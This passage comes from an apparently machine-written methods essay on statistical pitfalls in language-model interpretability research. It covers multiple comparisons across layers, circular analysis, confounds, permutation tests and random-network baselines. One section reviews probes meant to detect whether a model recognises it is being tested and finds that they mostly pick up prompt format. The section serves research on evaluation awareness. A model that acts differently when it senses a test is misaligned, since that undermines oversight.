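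A mixed model describes each score as the sum of a condition average, an offset for the template, an offset for the prompt and leftover noise. It treats the offsets as random draws from a population and estimates how much they vary. This is useful when clusters differ in size or overlap, as when the same prompts go to several models. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that one such model reproduces Miller's clustered formulas as special cases. The result depends on specifying the offsets correctly, and the paper includes its own first attempt as an example of getting them wrong.

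When the same templates appear in both conditions, the most common mistake is to use a statistical model that lets the average level vary between templates but not the size of the difference between conditions. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with a trial of two cat foods that records 56 meals but uses only seven cats. Some cats eat more at every meal, and some prefer one recipe. If the model accounts for appetite but not preference, the tastes of these seven cats can look like a fact about cats in general. In the paper's simulations, models that left out this kind of variation could have "catastrophically high" false-positive rates.

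Five or six clusters are a common minimum for estimating how much clusters vary, and even then the estimate is rough. With eight templates, averaging is usually safer and much easier to check.

### The unit depends on the claim

| Claim | What has to vary in the study | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| The model scores these sixteen prompts differently | Nothing, or the replies if they involve chance | None, or the reply |
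| The model scores this kind of prompt differently | Prompts | Prompt or template |
| The model responds to the property wherever it occurs | Kinds of prompt | Prompt set from a separate source |
| Language models respond to the property | Models | Model or family of models |

A claim about only the texts tested needs no statistical inference, because the model would produce the same sixteen scores if it were run on them again. The confidence intervals in the previous section are for claims about other prompts the researcher could have written.

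Papers disagree on whether repeated samples from one prompt count as separate observations. According to *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024), repeated runs of the same prompt are not independent trials, even at high temperature (a setting that makes word choice more random), because they all come from the same distribution. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), by contrast, treats each separately started session as an experimental unit. Independent draws from one distribution are good evidence about that distribution but not about other prompts, so the workflow also includes an offset for each item.

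The third claim needs several prompt sets built in different ways. Sixteen pairs by one writer may all reflect that writer's idea of how a test sounds, even if their topics vary. Heidari and colleagues found that the sign of a model's separation could depend on the benchmark, and more prompts from the same benchmark would not have revealed this.

### Do models have to be sampled?

Trott (2025) argues in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* that interpretability researchers want to draw conclusions about language models in general but have no principled way to generalize from the few they study. A model's internal mechanisms may depend on its architecture, initial parameters and training data. Nobody knows what a representative sample of possible models would be, and the available models exist mostly because of particular research or commercial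 interests. It is also unclear what it would mean for two models to have the same mechanism. Trott proposes five kinds of correspondence: components may have the same function, appear at the same stage of training, sit in the same position, relate to other components in the same way or have the same geometric arrangement.

One study examined when and where attention heads that attend to the immediately preceding token form in Pythia, a family of small open models. It covered four model sizes, with nine versions of each trained on the same data from different random seeds, for a total of 36 models. The heads emerged at nearly the same point in training, after about 1,000 steps, but their position varied. In the smallest model, they tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. An effect size measured at one layer may therefore not hold at the same layer of a model that differs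 only in its random seed.

In one analysis, Trott correlated the training curves of every pair of models and used the correlations as data points in a linear regression. Like pairwise distances, these correlations aren't independent. The 36 models form 630 pairs, but each model belongs to 35 of them, so the reported standard error of 0.002 is probably too small. The average correlation is still higher for models of the same size (0.99) than for models of different sizes (0.95), as expected.

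The main objection to Trott's argument is that a claim about one fixed model does not require a sample of models. To learn whether a particular Gemma model distinguishes tests from real use, researchers can measure that model directly and need to sample only the prompts. Trott accepts this for research that describes individual models, but he thinks most interpretability research aims at general mechanisms. Others object that automated tools could soon examine every new model from scratch. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how the models resemble each other.

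The objection is sound for papers that make only the narrower claim. Nadaf, for example, states in the abstract that all the measurements come from one model. One model is also enough to show that at least one language model has an ability, but not to support a title about what "language models" represent.

Taking more measurements on the same models does not extend a claim to other models. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* reports over 78,000 measurements from only eight models, none of which did better than chance at detecting whether researchers had altered its activations. Even if the eight were a random sample, this result would be compatible with up to 37% of such models having the ability. The paper limits its conclusion to current open-weight models and leaves the question open for larger and closed ones. The effective number of models may also be below eight, because developers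 train on overlapping data and borrow each other's designs. Two models from one family are related much as two prompts from one template are.

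## How far can unreported comparisons inflate the best result?

If two prompt conditions of eight prompts each do not truly differ, the absolute value of Hedges' g from a single comparison averages about 0.4. The largest value from 100 independent comparisons averages about 1.5, and the largest from 10,000 averages about 2.7, with an AUROC close to 1. Choosing the right unit of analysis does not prevent this inflation, because a researcher can correctly treat each prompt as one observation at every layer and still report only the layer with the largest effect.

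### The choices behind one number

Anyone who analyses activations has to settle several questions before there is a g to report. A modest list for a model with 32 layers might look like this:

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | any | 32 |
| Tokens | last token, average over the prompt, average over the reply | 3 |
| Component | the layer's whole output, its attention heads together, the rest of the layer | 3 |
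| Measure | projection onto a direction, cosine distance, length of the activation | 3 |
| Prompt wording | first draft, revised draft | 2 |
| Exclusions | keep every prompt, drop odd ones | 2 |
| Model | three available models | 3 |

Multiplying the numbers in the last column gives 10,368 possible analyses. Nobody runs them all, and many would give nearly the same answer, but most take only seconds once the activations are saved. A search through features is even larger. The sparse autoencoder of Basu and colleagues has 16,384 features, and each could supply a score.

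### What chance produces

Suppose a researcher tests 32 independent layers and the conditions do not differ in any of them. Each test has a 95% chance of giving a p-value above 0.05, so the chance that all 32 do is 0.95³², or 19%. In the other 81% of such studies, at least one layer is "significant". With eight prompts per condition, a significant layer has a g above 1.01 or below −1.01.

| Independent comparisons | Chance of at least one p < 0.05 | Average largest g | Average largest AUROC |
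|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 40% | 0.98 | 0.78 |
| 32 | 81% | 1.27 | 0.84 |
| 100 | 99% | 1.55 | 0.89 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 2.70 | 0.996 |

These figures are for eight prompts per condition, normally distributed scores and no true effect. They are based on the absolute value of g and the larger of AUROC and 1 − AUROC, because someone looking for any difference would accept either direction. In 79% of searches over 10,000 independent scores, at least one score separates the two conditions perfectly.

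With twenty prompts per condition, the largest g averages about 0.9 over 100 comparisons and 1.4 over 10,000. Adding prompts makes the largest g smaller, but it doesn't change the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05, because the g needed for significance also shrinks.

### Layers that resemble one another

Real layers are far from independent, because each adds something to the activation it receives. A prompt with an unusually high score at layer 15 will probably have one at layer 16 too. If the scores at every pair of layers had a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one significant layer among 32 would fall from 81% to about 52%, the same as for 14 independent layers. With a correlation of 0.9, it would be about 17%, the same as for four. The equivalent number of independent layers is larger at stricter significance thresholds, because extreme results coincide less often than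 moderate ones.

*False-Positive Psychology* (Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn, 2011) simulates studies that record two measures with a correlation of 0.5 and test the first, the second and their average. At least one test gives a false positive in 9.5% of these studies, which is about the rate for two independent tests and below the 14% for three.

Correlation reduces the effective number of comparisons less for choices other than the layer. Two features of a sparse autoencoder can be almost unrelated, and changing the prompts or the model adds new sampling error. If 32 layers count as four comparisons, but the researcher also tries three models and two sets of prompts, the effective number rises to about 24.

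### Searching, and choosing after a look at the data

Simmons and colleagues simulated studies with 20 observations per condition and no true effect. They let the researcher choose between two measures, add ten observations per condition if the first test failed, adjust for a second variable or not, and drop one of three conditions or not. The option to add observations raised the false-positive rate from 5% to 7.7%, the option to adjust raised it to 11.7%, and the option to drop a condition raised it to 12.6%. A researcher free to do all four would find something significant in 60.7% of studies. Testing more often also raises the false-positive rate. Someone who starts with ten observations per condition, tests after each further one and stops at 50 gets a significant result 22% of the time. Writing a few more prompts because the first ten "nearly worked" inflates the false-positive rate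 in the same way.

Replication Index's *False False Positive Psychology* (2021) objects that each choice adds little by itself and that stricter thresholds are much harder to reach by searching. The original simulations partly support this, since all four choices together give p < 0.01 in 21.5% of studies. That is still more than twenty times the nominal rate, and activation research usually involves more than four choices.

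A p-value can be wrong even when the researcher ran only one analysis. In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) distinguish three cases: a single test chosen before the data came in, a single test whose details depend on the data, and "fishing", where someone runs many tests and reports the best. They believe the second is the common case. Its p-value is wrong because different data would have led the researcher to a different, equally reasonable test, which would have had its own chance of a false positive.

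In the invented study with eight prompts per condition, g is 0.97 and p is 0.06. Suppose the researcher rereads the prompts, decides that the condition B prompt with a score of 8 is ambiguous, and drops it. This one exclusion raises g to 1.32 and lowers p to 0.02. The researcher may be right about the prompt and did not search for a better result, but nobody would have reread the prompt if it had scored 3.

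A full list of the analyses performed is therefore necessary but not sufficient. In its statement on p-values, the American Statistical Association asks researchers to disclose how many analyses they conducted and which ones. Gelman (2016), in *The problems with p-values are not just with p-values*, agrees but adds that a valid p-value also depends on what the researchers would have done with other data. They can establish that only by choosing their analysis beforehand, for instance in a pre-registration.

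### Selecting and measuring on the same data

If a researcher uses the same scores to find the best layer and to measure the effect there, the effect size is too large, even if the p-value is corrected for the search. This is called circular analysis, or double dipping. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* applies the term to any grouping, region or removal of outliers that a researcher chooses after the fact using a criterion related to the outcome.

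Brain imaging researchers argued publicly about this in 2009. A scan divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, much as a model divides into layers and features. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) asked why so many papers found correlations above 0.8 between brain activity and personality, when neither can be measured reliably enough for that. They requested details about 55 articles and received them for 53. In 28 cases, the researchers had selected voxels that correlated with the personality measure, then reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data. When Vul and colleagues repeated the procedure on random numbers for ten simulated subjects with 10,000 voxels each, the selected voxels showed a very high correlation and a convincing scatter plot.

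Splitting the data into training and test sets does not prevent inflation if the selection has already used all the data. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, selected voxels using all of their scans, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier appeared to identify which of two tasks a person was doing, and which kind of object they saw, with over 90% accuracy, but the same procedure did equally well on random numbers. When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy fell to chance for the random numbers and for the task in the real data. Accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and remained significant. In activation research, the equivalent mistake is to rank layers or features on all the prompts and then cross-validate a probe on the top-ranked ones.

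Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 42% of 134 brain-imaging papers published in five leading journals in 2008, although they did not think that all of these papers were wrong in their main claims. Nichols and Poline (2009), in *Commentary on Vul et al.'s (2009) "Puzzlingly High Correlations"*, called the criticism overstated and defended the field's corrected significance tests. Vul and colleagues accept that a properly corrected test can show that some correlation exists, but doubt that the corrections were always done properly. Even a proper correction does not make the reported size of the correlation reliable.

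In several recent papers that measured the effect of choosing a layer, the choice usually made little difference. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes twelve layers per model, and its best layer beats a layer chosen on other parts of the data by 0.001 to 0.019 in accuracy, averaged over each task. When *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) chooses on one half of the held-out data and reports on the other, the layer used in the paper is within 0.006 AUROC of the best one. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a bias of +0.005 for one model and −0.026 for another, but these figures compare a careful selection with a fixed setting rather than with the best of all settings, so they provide little evidence about the effect of picking the maximum.

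These results do not carry over to small studies, where sampling error is larger. The 95% intervals for AUROC in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* are less than 0.02 wide, so sampling error can hardly inflate the best result of a search. The interval for the invented study runs from 0.47 to 0.92.

The direction of the selection bias also matters. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) chooses the best layer separately for each new kind of text and still finds that its probes transfer poorly. This choice could only have made transfer look better, so it cannot explain the poor result. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) tests how much AUROC a probe trained on textbook language loses on other styles of writing. Its main analysis uses the test results to pick the best layer for each style, which makes the loss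 look smaller. The loss rises to 0.160 AUROC when the layer is chosen on textbook language alone, as it would have to be when using the probe on a new style. The paper reports the results under all three of its selection rules.

### How to correct for the search

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of comparisons. For 32 layers, 0.05 becomes 0.0016, and with eight prompts per condition, g has to exceed 1.85 instead of 1.01 to be significant. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%, whatever the correlation between layers. It would probably also remove the significant results from the uncorrected map of sentiment in a random network that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows as a warning.

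A researcher can correct confidence intervals the same way, by using 99.84% intervals instead of 95% ones. If the best of 32 layers has a g of 1.5 with eight prompts per condition, the 95% interval is 0.37 to 2.63 and the 99.84% interval is −0.32 to 3.32. The wider interval accounts for the search across layers, but it is still centred on the inflated estimate of 1.5.

Controlling the false discovery rate is less strict than the Bonferroni correction. It limits the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant, which suits a scan meant to produce a list of candidates. In the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, the researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/K, the second with 2 × 0.05/K, and so on, where K is the number of comparisons. The last p-value that falls below its limit counts as significant, along with all the smaller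 ones. Suppose a scan of 32 layers gives one p-value per layer, and the five smallest are 0.0004, 0.002, 0.004, 0.006 and 0.03. Their limits are 0.0016, 0.0031, 0.0047, 0.0063 and 0.0078. If no larger p-value meets its limit, four layers pass, whereas only the first would pass Bonferroni.

For layers, permutation of the maximum is usually the better choice, because it takes account of their correlation automatically:

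1. Compute g at every layer and note the largest in size.
2. Shuffle the condition labels of the prompts, using the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Compute g at every layer again and record the largest.
4. Repeat a few thousand times. The corrected p-value is the share of shuffles whose largest g is at least as large as the real one, counting the real labelling among the shuffles.

If the layers are nearly identical, the largest shuffled g will be only slightly larger than a single layer's, and the correction will be small. Each shuffle has to repeat every step that used the labels, including fitting a direction or a probe. The same loop can include other searches, such as those over token positions or distance measures. Kriegeskorte and colleagues used the same principle when they simulated their analysis 1,000 times with no effect present, to find how large the largest cluster of active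 voxels would be by chance.

None of these procedures corrects the effect size, so the researcher has to choose the layer with some prompts and measure the effect with others. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data before using the evaluation sets. Vera also chooses layers without using the test questions, and reports results for one set of layers fixed in advance for all models. With sixteen prompts, however, an even split leaves only four per condition to measure with, and a Mann–Whitney test on four against four is significant only if the separation is perfect (p = 0.03). To use the prompts more efficiently, the researcher can leave out one part at a time, choose the layer on the rest, and measure the effect on the part left out, though the chosen layer may then differ from one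 part to the next.

### Intervals that allow for looking and choosing

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) gives intervals for related studies in which researchers change activations and measure the effect on the output. For example, they might copy part of the activations from one prompt's run into another's and record how much of the original behaviour returns. Each trial must yield a score between 0 and 1, and the intervals are for the average score over a stated population of prompts and changes.

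The method produces an interval after each trial, and with 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true average. A researcher can therefore check after each trial and stop as soon as the result looks good without losing this guarantee. With ordinary significance tests, stopping this way raised the false-positive rate to 22% in simulations by Simmons and colleagues. Asiaee tested the method with 500 runs per setting, some of which stopped at the first interval that excluded a given value, and found that coverage never fell below the nominal level.

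This guarantee covers one quantity that the researcher named in advance. For the best of K components, Asiaee suggests dividing the permitted error δ by K (the Bonferroni correction), dropping weak candidates early, or controlling the false discovery rate. Papers that do none of these should state that their intervals are optimistic. The Bonferroni correction widens intervals only modestly. For n trials fixed in advance, the simplest interval in the paper extends √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)] on either side. Dividing a δ of 0.05 by 32 makes this interval 39% wider, and dividing it by 10,000 makes it 87% wider.

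This method is of little use in very small studies. With eight trials, the simplest interval already extends 0.48 on either side before any correction. A sharper version needed 102 to 118 trials to show that small sets of attention heads in GPT-2 restored at least 90% of a behaviour. The method does not apply directly to Hedges' g, which has no upper limit. It would apply to AUROC if the researcher paired the prompts at random and scored each pair 1 for a correct ranking, ½ for a tie or 0 for an incorrect ranking.

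### When nobody says how many comparisons there were

Readers seldom know K, but they can turn the Bonferroni correction around. Dividing 0.05 by the reported p-value gives the number of comparisons that would undo the result:

| Result | Two-sided p | Comparisons it survives |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect separation, 5 against 5 | 0.008 | 6 |
| g of 1.5, 8 per condition | 0.007 | 7 |
| Perfect separation, 8 against 8 | 0.00016 | 320 |
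| g of 1.5, 20 per condition | 0.00002 | 2,300 |
| Perfect separation, 10 against 10 | 0.00001 | 4,600 |

The reader then compares this break-even count with the number of analyses that a reasonable person might have run. Perfect separation of two groups of eight survives a search over 32 layers, three ways of reading the tokens and three measures, which makes 288 comparisons. It does not survive if one more choice between two options doubles the count to 576. The p-value of 0.002 that Castillo and colleagues report for one model would survive 25 comparisons, and many models have more layers than that. *Knowing When Not to Answer* gives p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³ for the weakest of its headline AUROCs, which comes from 423 cases. That result would survive about 250 billion comparisons, far more than the 49 the paper corrects for.

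The count assumes that comparisons are independent, so it is too strict for results from neighbouring layers, which tend to be correlated. It is too lenient if the reader includes only the analyses that the paper mentions, because the total should also include those the researcher would have run if the data had looked different (Gelman and Loken). The count is meaningless if the p-value itis based on is wrong, for example because the researcher treated tokens as independent or tested a direction on the same prompts used to fit it.

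### Do corrections hide real effects?

Correcting for many comparisons can hide a real effect. With eight prompts per condition and a true effect of 1 at one layer, an uncorrected test at that layer detects the effect 46% of the time. After a Bonferroni correction for 32 layers, it does so about 7% of the time. Asiaee regards Bonferroni as most wasteful when researchers scan many components. Choosing one layer in advance avoids the correction but may miss the effect. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) finds that the best layer for detecting social bias differs between models and kinds of bias, and that the last layer is never the best. It therefore advises scanning all layers of each model.

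Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more prompts, but the number needed grows much more slowly than the number of comparisons. Detecting a true effect of 1 with 80% power takes 17 prompts per condition for a single comparison, 35 with a correction for 32 comparisons and 64 with a correction for 10,000. A researcher who cannot write that many can still scan every layer, publish the results for all of them and describe the best layer as a candidate for a later test.

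Another remedy is to estimate all the effects together. "Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons", by Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima, recommends a multilevel model, which pulls noisy estimates towards their common average, much as shrinkage does for a single g. Gelman (2014), in *In one of life's horrible ironies*, remarks that he later spent a lot of time worrying about multiple comparisons. Fitting the multilevel model requires the results from all layers, so a reader who sees only the best one cannot use it.

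### Is a smooth profile evidence?

Researchers often defend a chosen layer by pointing to the results at neighbouring layers. If g rises steadily from layer 10 to layer 18 and then falls, the peak seems unlikely to be an accident. *Knowing When Not to Answer* reports one set of AUROCs that stays between 0.885 and 0.934 at every layer after the input in all four models, and concludes that choosing the layer could not have produced them. That conclusion is right, and a flat profile is a good answer to the suspicion that a layer was hand-picked.

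A smooth profile across layers is much weaker evidence that the effect is real. The layers all process the same prompts, and each builds on the one before. If the eight A prompts happen to be a little longer or more formal than the B prompts, the resulting gap will also rise and fall smoothly. Vul and colleagues describe a similar argument in brain imaging, where researchers trusted clusters of active voxels because they expected noise to differ from one voxel to the next. Neighbouring layers clearly share noise. A researcher can check how smooth chance profiles look by plotting the profiles for twenty random shuffles of the labels next to the real one. If several of them show a hump of similar height, the real profile's hump is no evidence of a difference between the conditions.

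## Does a large difference show what the authors say it shows?

A large effect size shows that two prompt conditions differ, but not why. Even when the estimate is precise and the analysis corrects for every comparison the researchers made, the effect can still come from a confound, a second difference between the conditions that could produce the effect by itself. Adding prompts of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the confound.

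### How a confound enters the score

Some scores depend directly on prompt length. If a prompt's score is a feature's highest value on any token, longer prompts have more chances to reach a high value. If token values were independent and normally distributed, comparing 100-token prompts with 50-token prompts would produce a d of about 0.6 even if the conditions differed in no other way.

Vocabulary matters because an activation carries information about the current token and the earlier ones. If several A prompts contain the word "exam", a direction computed from the difference between conditions will partly be a direction for that word. Format strongly affects the activation at the last token, which the model uses to predict the next one. For example, the next token is likely to be a letter after a list of answer options, but the start of a sentence after a casual question. Translating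 one condition into another language changes both vocabulary and length, since the same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others.

A text's source can affect a model's activations more than its content does. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) measures how tightly the activations for emotional texts cluster, using a silhouette score that runs from −1 to 1. In the base version of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the score was 0.117 when texts were grouped by the stimulus set they came from and 0.044 when they were grouped by emotion. In the instruction-tuned version, grouping by emotion gave the higher score, 0.091 compared with 0.066 for stimulus set.

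Topic causes a similar problem in tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. Braun explains that many of these tests compare texts published before and after a cutoff date. The two sets differ in topic, and classifiers that never query the model can tell them apart. One activation probe reached an AUROC of 0.698 on texts split by date. It reached only 0.540 and 0.519 when researchers deliberately trained models on some items from a dataset and the probe had to distinguish those from other items in the same dataset. Those models were trained on the items only once or twice, so weak memorization may explain part of the drop.

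### A probe for tests that detected their format

Benchmark questions usually look like exam questions, and messages from real users usually don't. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated a prompt's format from its source by using all four combinations. She took benchmark questions and user messages, had a language model rewrite some of the user messages as benchmark questions, and added opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as casual-looking test material. She also matched the lengths of the first two sets, because the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the user messages 113.

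One probe learned from benchmark questions and ordinary user messages alone, and a second learned from all four sets. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe classified as a test at layer 24 of a Llama model:

| Prompts | Probe trained on two sets | Probe trained on four sets |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User messages | 0% | 0% |
| User messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
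| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |

The first probe's classifications depended on the benchmark format. It still classified almost all user messages as ordinary use after they were rewritten in a formal academic tone without that format. Confounds can also hide an effect. Some rewritten messages accidentally included answers, and when Devbunova removed these, the share classified as tests rose from 55–70% to about 94%.

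*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes the second probe as recovering a genuine signal of context. The data don't establish this. All the "ordinary use" prompts came from one collection of user chats and all the "test" prompts came from elsewhere, so the probe could have learned to recognise the chat collection by its topics. An opening line of dialogue also gives a model little reason to think it is being tested. Neither probe classified any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as a test, although they were all tests.

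### Features that looked like reasoning

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* examines a common method of finding "reasoning features" by looking for features that are more active on worked reasoning than on other text. Worked reasoning also contains many stock phrases, such as "wait" and "I need to", so a feature that detects a phrase can be mistaken for one that detects reasoning.

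The researchers took 1,000 passages of up to 64 tokens from each of three collections: solutions to mathematics problems, step-by-step answers to general questions, and web text. They ranked features by the Cohen's d between reasoning and web text and kept the top 100. They did this in 22 configurations: 14 main combinations of model, layer and reasoning collection, six with other models, and two with other ranking measures.

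Each feature also had to pass a Bonferroni-corrected test at p ≤ 0.01 and reach an AUROC of 0.6. The average d in the main configurations ranged from 0.675 to 1.043. With 1,000 passages per condition, the 95% interval for a d of 0.8 is 0.71 to 0.89, so sampling error and the search through features cannot explain averages this large.

The researchers define a genuine reasoning feature by three strict criteria:

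- it is reliably active on text that involves reasoning, and much less active on other text;
- it is not active on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning;
- it stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

Ranking by d tests only the first criterion. The researchers tested the second by inserting a few of each feature's associated tokens into web passages. This raised activation by a d of at least 0.2 for 45% to 90% of the candidates in the main configurations, and for 43% to 96% across all 22 configurations. Only 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations reached a d of 0.8, which the researchers required before calling a feature fully "token-driven".

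The researchers tried eight ways of inserting tokens and kept the largest d for each feature. This selection would explain little of a large d, because with 500 passages per condition, the largest of eight d values would average only about 0.09 if the tokens had no effect.

Inserted tokens did not fully reproduce the response to reasoning. In one configuration, they raised mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 for reasoning text. The median rose from 26 to 69, less than half the 144 for reasoning text, so the similarity in means depends partly on some very high values.

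When the inserted tokens did not activate a feature, the researchers used another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to look for counterexamples. Gemini guessed what the feature detects, then wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate it and paraphrases of reasoning meant to leave it inactive. Non-reasoning text counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's highest activation on reasoning text, and a paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds per feature and made the final classification. It classified none of the 248 features tested in the main configurations as genuine, and 236 as confounds with high confidence. It also classified none of the 117 features from three other models as genuine.

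The overlap between feature lists is simpler evidence, because measuring it doesn't require judging what counts as reasoning. In the Gemma 3 models, the top-100 lists for the two reasoning collections shared only 11 to 32 features. If most of the top-ranked features were for reasoning in general, the lists should have overlapped more.

### What a defender could reply

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One feature was active on a text about assembling a bookshelf, whose writer works out which board goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. The paper counts this as text without reasoning, but many people would call it practical reasoning. Some of the paraphrases that the paper counts as reasoning arguably contain none. One replaces a plan for answering a question about AI ethics with a plain statement about biased training data, so a real reasoning feature could correctly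 be inactive on it.

A defender could also say that the criteria are too strict. Gemini could write up to 50 texts of each kind per feature and needed only three successes of each, so it might find exceptions for almost any feature. The failure of all 248 features would be much more informative if a positive control, such as a feature for French text, passed the same procedure.

The third reply is that reasoning may be spread over many features. The researchers accept this possibility, and their theory gives a reason to expect it. Training a sparse autoencoder penalizes every active feature. Suppose that reasoning text always has one cue of strength 1, plus variation of the same total strength spread over 100 directions. A penalty that subtracts 0.2 from every component leaves the cue at 0.8. The components of the variation are typically only 0.1 each, so most of them drop to zero and only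 about 1% of the variation's squared length remains. This deliberately simple model shows how the method could find the cue and miss the reasoning even if the activations contain both.

In a small experiment, the researchers also amplified three of the top features while the model answered hard questions. Accuracy on a science test fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3% for the three features. They describe these effects as minimal changes or degradations, but 13.6% is well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Amplification that strong may have damaged the model's output, so the experiment is weak evidence for either side.

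The paper therefore supports only the limited conclusion that a high d between reasoning and web text is poor evidence that a single feature represents reasoning. Its tests do not rule out that the models have an internal representation of reasoning.

### A dead salmon and an untrained network

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. Some places in its brain appeared to respond to the photographs because the researchers used a standard analysis without correcting for the number of places tested.

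*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same idea to language models. Its authors replaced all the trained weights of BERT, an early language model, with random ones, then gave it 300 sentences from film reviews. They averaged the activations over tokens and correlated the main components of each layer with whether the review was positive. Many correlations had p < 0.05. A probe also predicted the sentiment of held-out sentences better than chance.

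Correcting for multiple comparisons would probably remove the correlations but not the probe's success, because the probe uses real information in the input. Even a random network gives "wonderful" and "dreadful" different activations, and their averages still carry information about which words a review contains. A probe can use that information even if the network has learned nothing about sentiment.

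The paper's remedy is to repeat the analysis on many randomised networks and compare the results. If B is the number of random networks, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1)

Twenty random networks are enough for a p-value of 0.048, and 100 for one of 0.0099. The authors used 100 in each of three experiments:

| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with randomised networks |
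|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of 1,000 sentences, BERT | Every layer is clearly better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech in 500 sentences, BERT | Large effects | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of place names, Pythia | The word embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance | The last layers are about 25 standard deviations better |

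The sentiment result means that beating chance on this task is no evidence of learning. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, because its advantage over random networks grew in later layers, and a non-significant difference doesn't prove that the two are equal.

In the geography experiment, the authors kept the trained embeddings, which are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before the first layer, and randomised only the layers above. Random layers reduced the explained variance to about 38%, while trained layers slightly increased it. The difference of 25 standard deviations looks enormous because the random networks differ so little from one another. Dividing by a small standard deviation can make a modest raw difference look large, as it can with Hedges' g.

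### Four kinds of failure

The paper distinguishes four reasons why an explanation of a network can be wrong:

| Failure | Meaning | Example with prompt conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error | Other prompts or settings would give another result, or a correction is missing | The best of 32 layers, with an ordinary p-value |
| Misspecification | Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits poorly | One direction for a property that needs several |
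| Non-identifiability | Incompatible explanations fit equally well | A prompts are both longer and more formal |
| Mismatch between measurement and claim | The researchers measured something other than what they claim | A probe can read sentiment, so "the model uses sentiment" |

The authors consider non-identifiability the deepest problem. In their example, two components both copy the input, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Removing one component changes nothing, so an explanation that mentions only the first fits as well as one that mentions only the second. Setting either component to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output, which shows that both matter. The equivalent for prompts is to write long informal and short formal ones, so that length and formality are no longer correlated.

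The authors answer five alternative views. Some researchers expect better methods to solve these problems one at a time, but the authors reply that many of the improvements so far, such as random baselines, are statistical remedies introduced case by case. Realists believe that a network implements one particular algorithm, but they still need evidence that identifies it. Preferring simple explanations can help, but it doesn't settle which of the two equally simple explanations in the example is right. Others treat explanations as descriptive statistics. The authors accept this for purely descriptive claims but not for claims about what a component does. Engineers may care only whether an explanation is useful, but testing usefulness also requires a baseline and a margin of error. The authors exempt exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses.

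### Controls, step by step

Each control rules out a different explanation, and several of them do nothing about a confound in the prompts. Suppose that the A prompts are longer and the score responds only to length:

| Control | Would this false result survive? |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Yes |
| Random directions | Usually |
| Randomised networks | Sometimes |
| Prompts matched in length | No |
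| A third condition as long as A, without the property | No |

**Matched prompts.** The researcher first lists the surface differences between conditions, such as the number of tokens, the final punctuation and the most common words. The researcher then writes pairs of prompts that differ only in the property being studied, or selects matched prompts from a larger pool. Devbunova divided the benchmark questions into 30 length bands and drew the same number of user messages from each. After matching, the researcher calculates AUROC with length alone as the score, which should be close to 0.5. A nonsignificant t test on length is not enough to show that the conditions match, because with eight prompts per condition it would miss most real differences.

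Even closely matched wording can differ in two ways. Heidari and colleagues' pairs contrast "a real user" with "an AI evaluator", so the second phrase changes both who is speaking and why. Adding "a real evaluator" and "an AI user" would separate the two. If the score changed with "AI" but not with "evaluator", the direction would have little to do with tests.

Castillo and colleagues compare their identity prompt with a generic prompt of the same length, which rules out length as an explanation. But any other difference between the two prompts could still explain the effect, so showing whether identity is responsible would require several prompts of each kind.

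The researchers also control for the model's own replies. A model with a different identity writes different text, and that text changes later activations. They therefore use teacher forcing, which feeds the model the same fixed reply after each prompt, so only the prompt can cause a difference. By this test, the prompt accounted for about 30% of the original signal in one measure, which is based on the angles between activations. The rest presumably came from the different replies.

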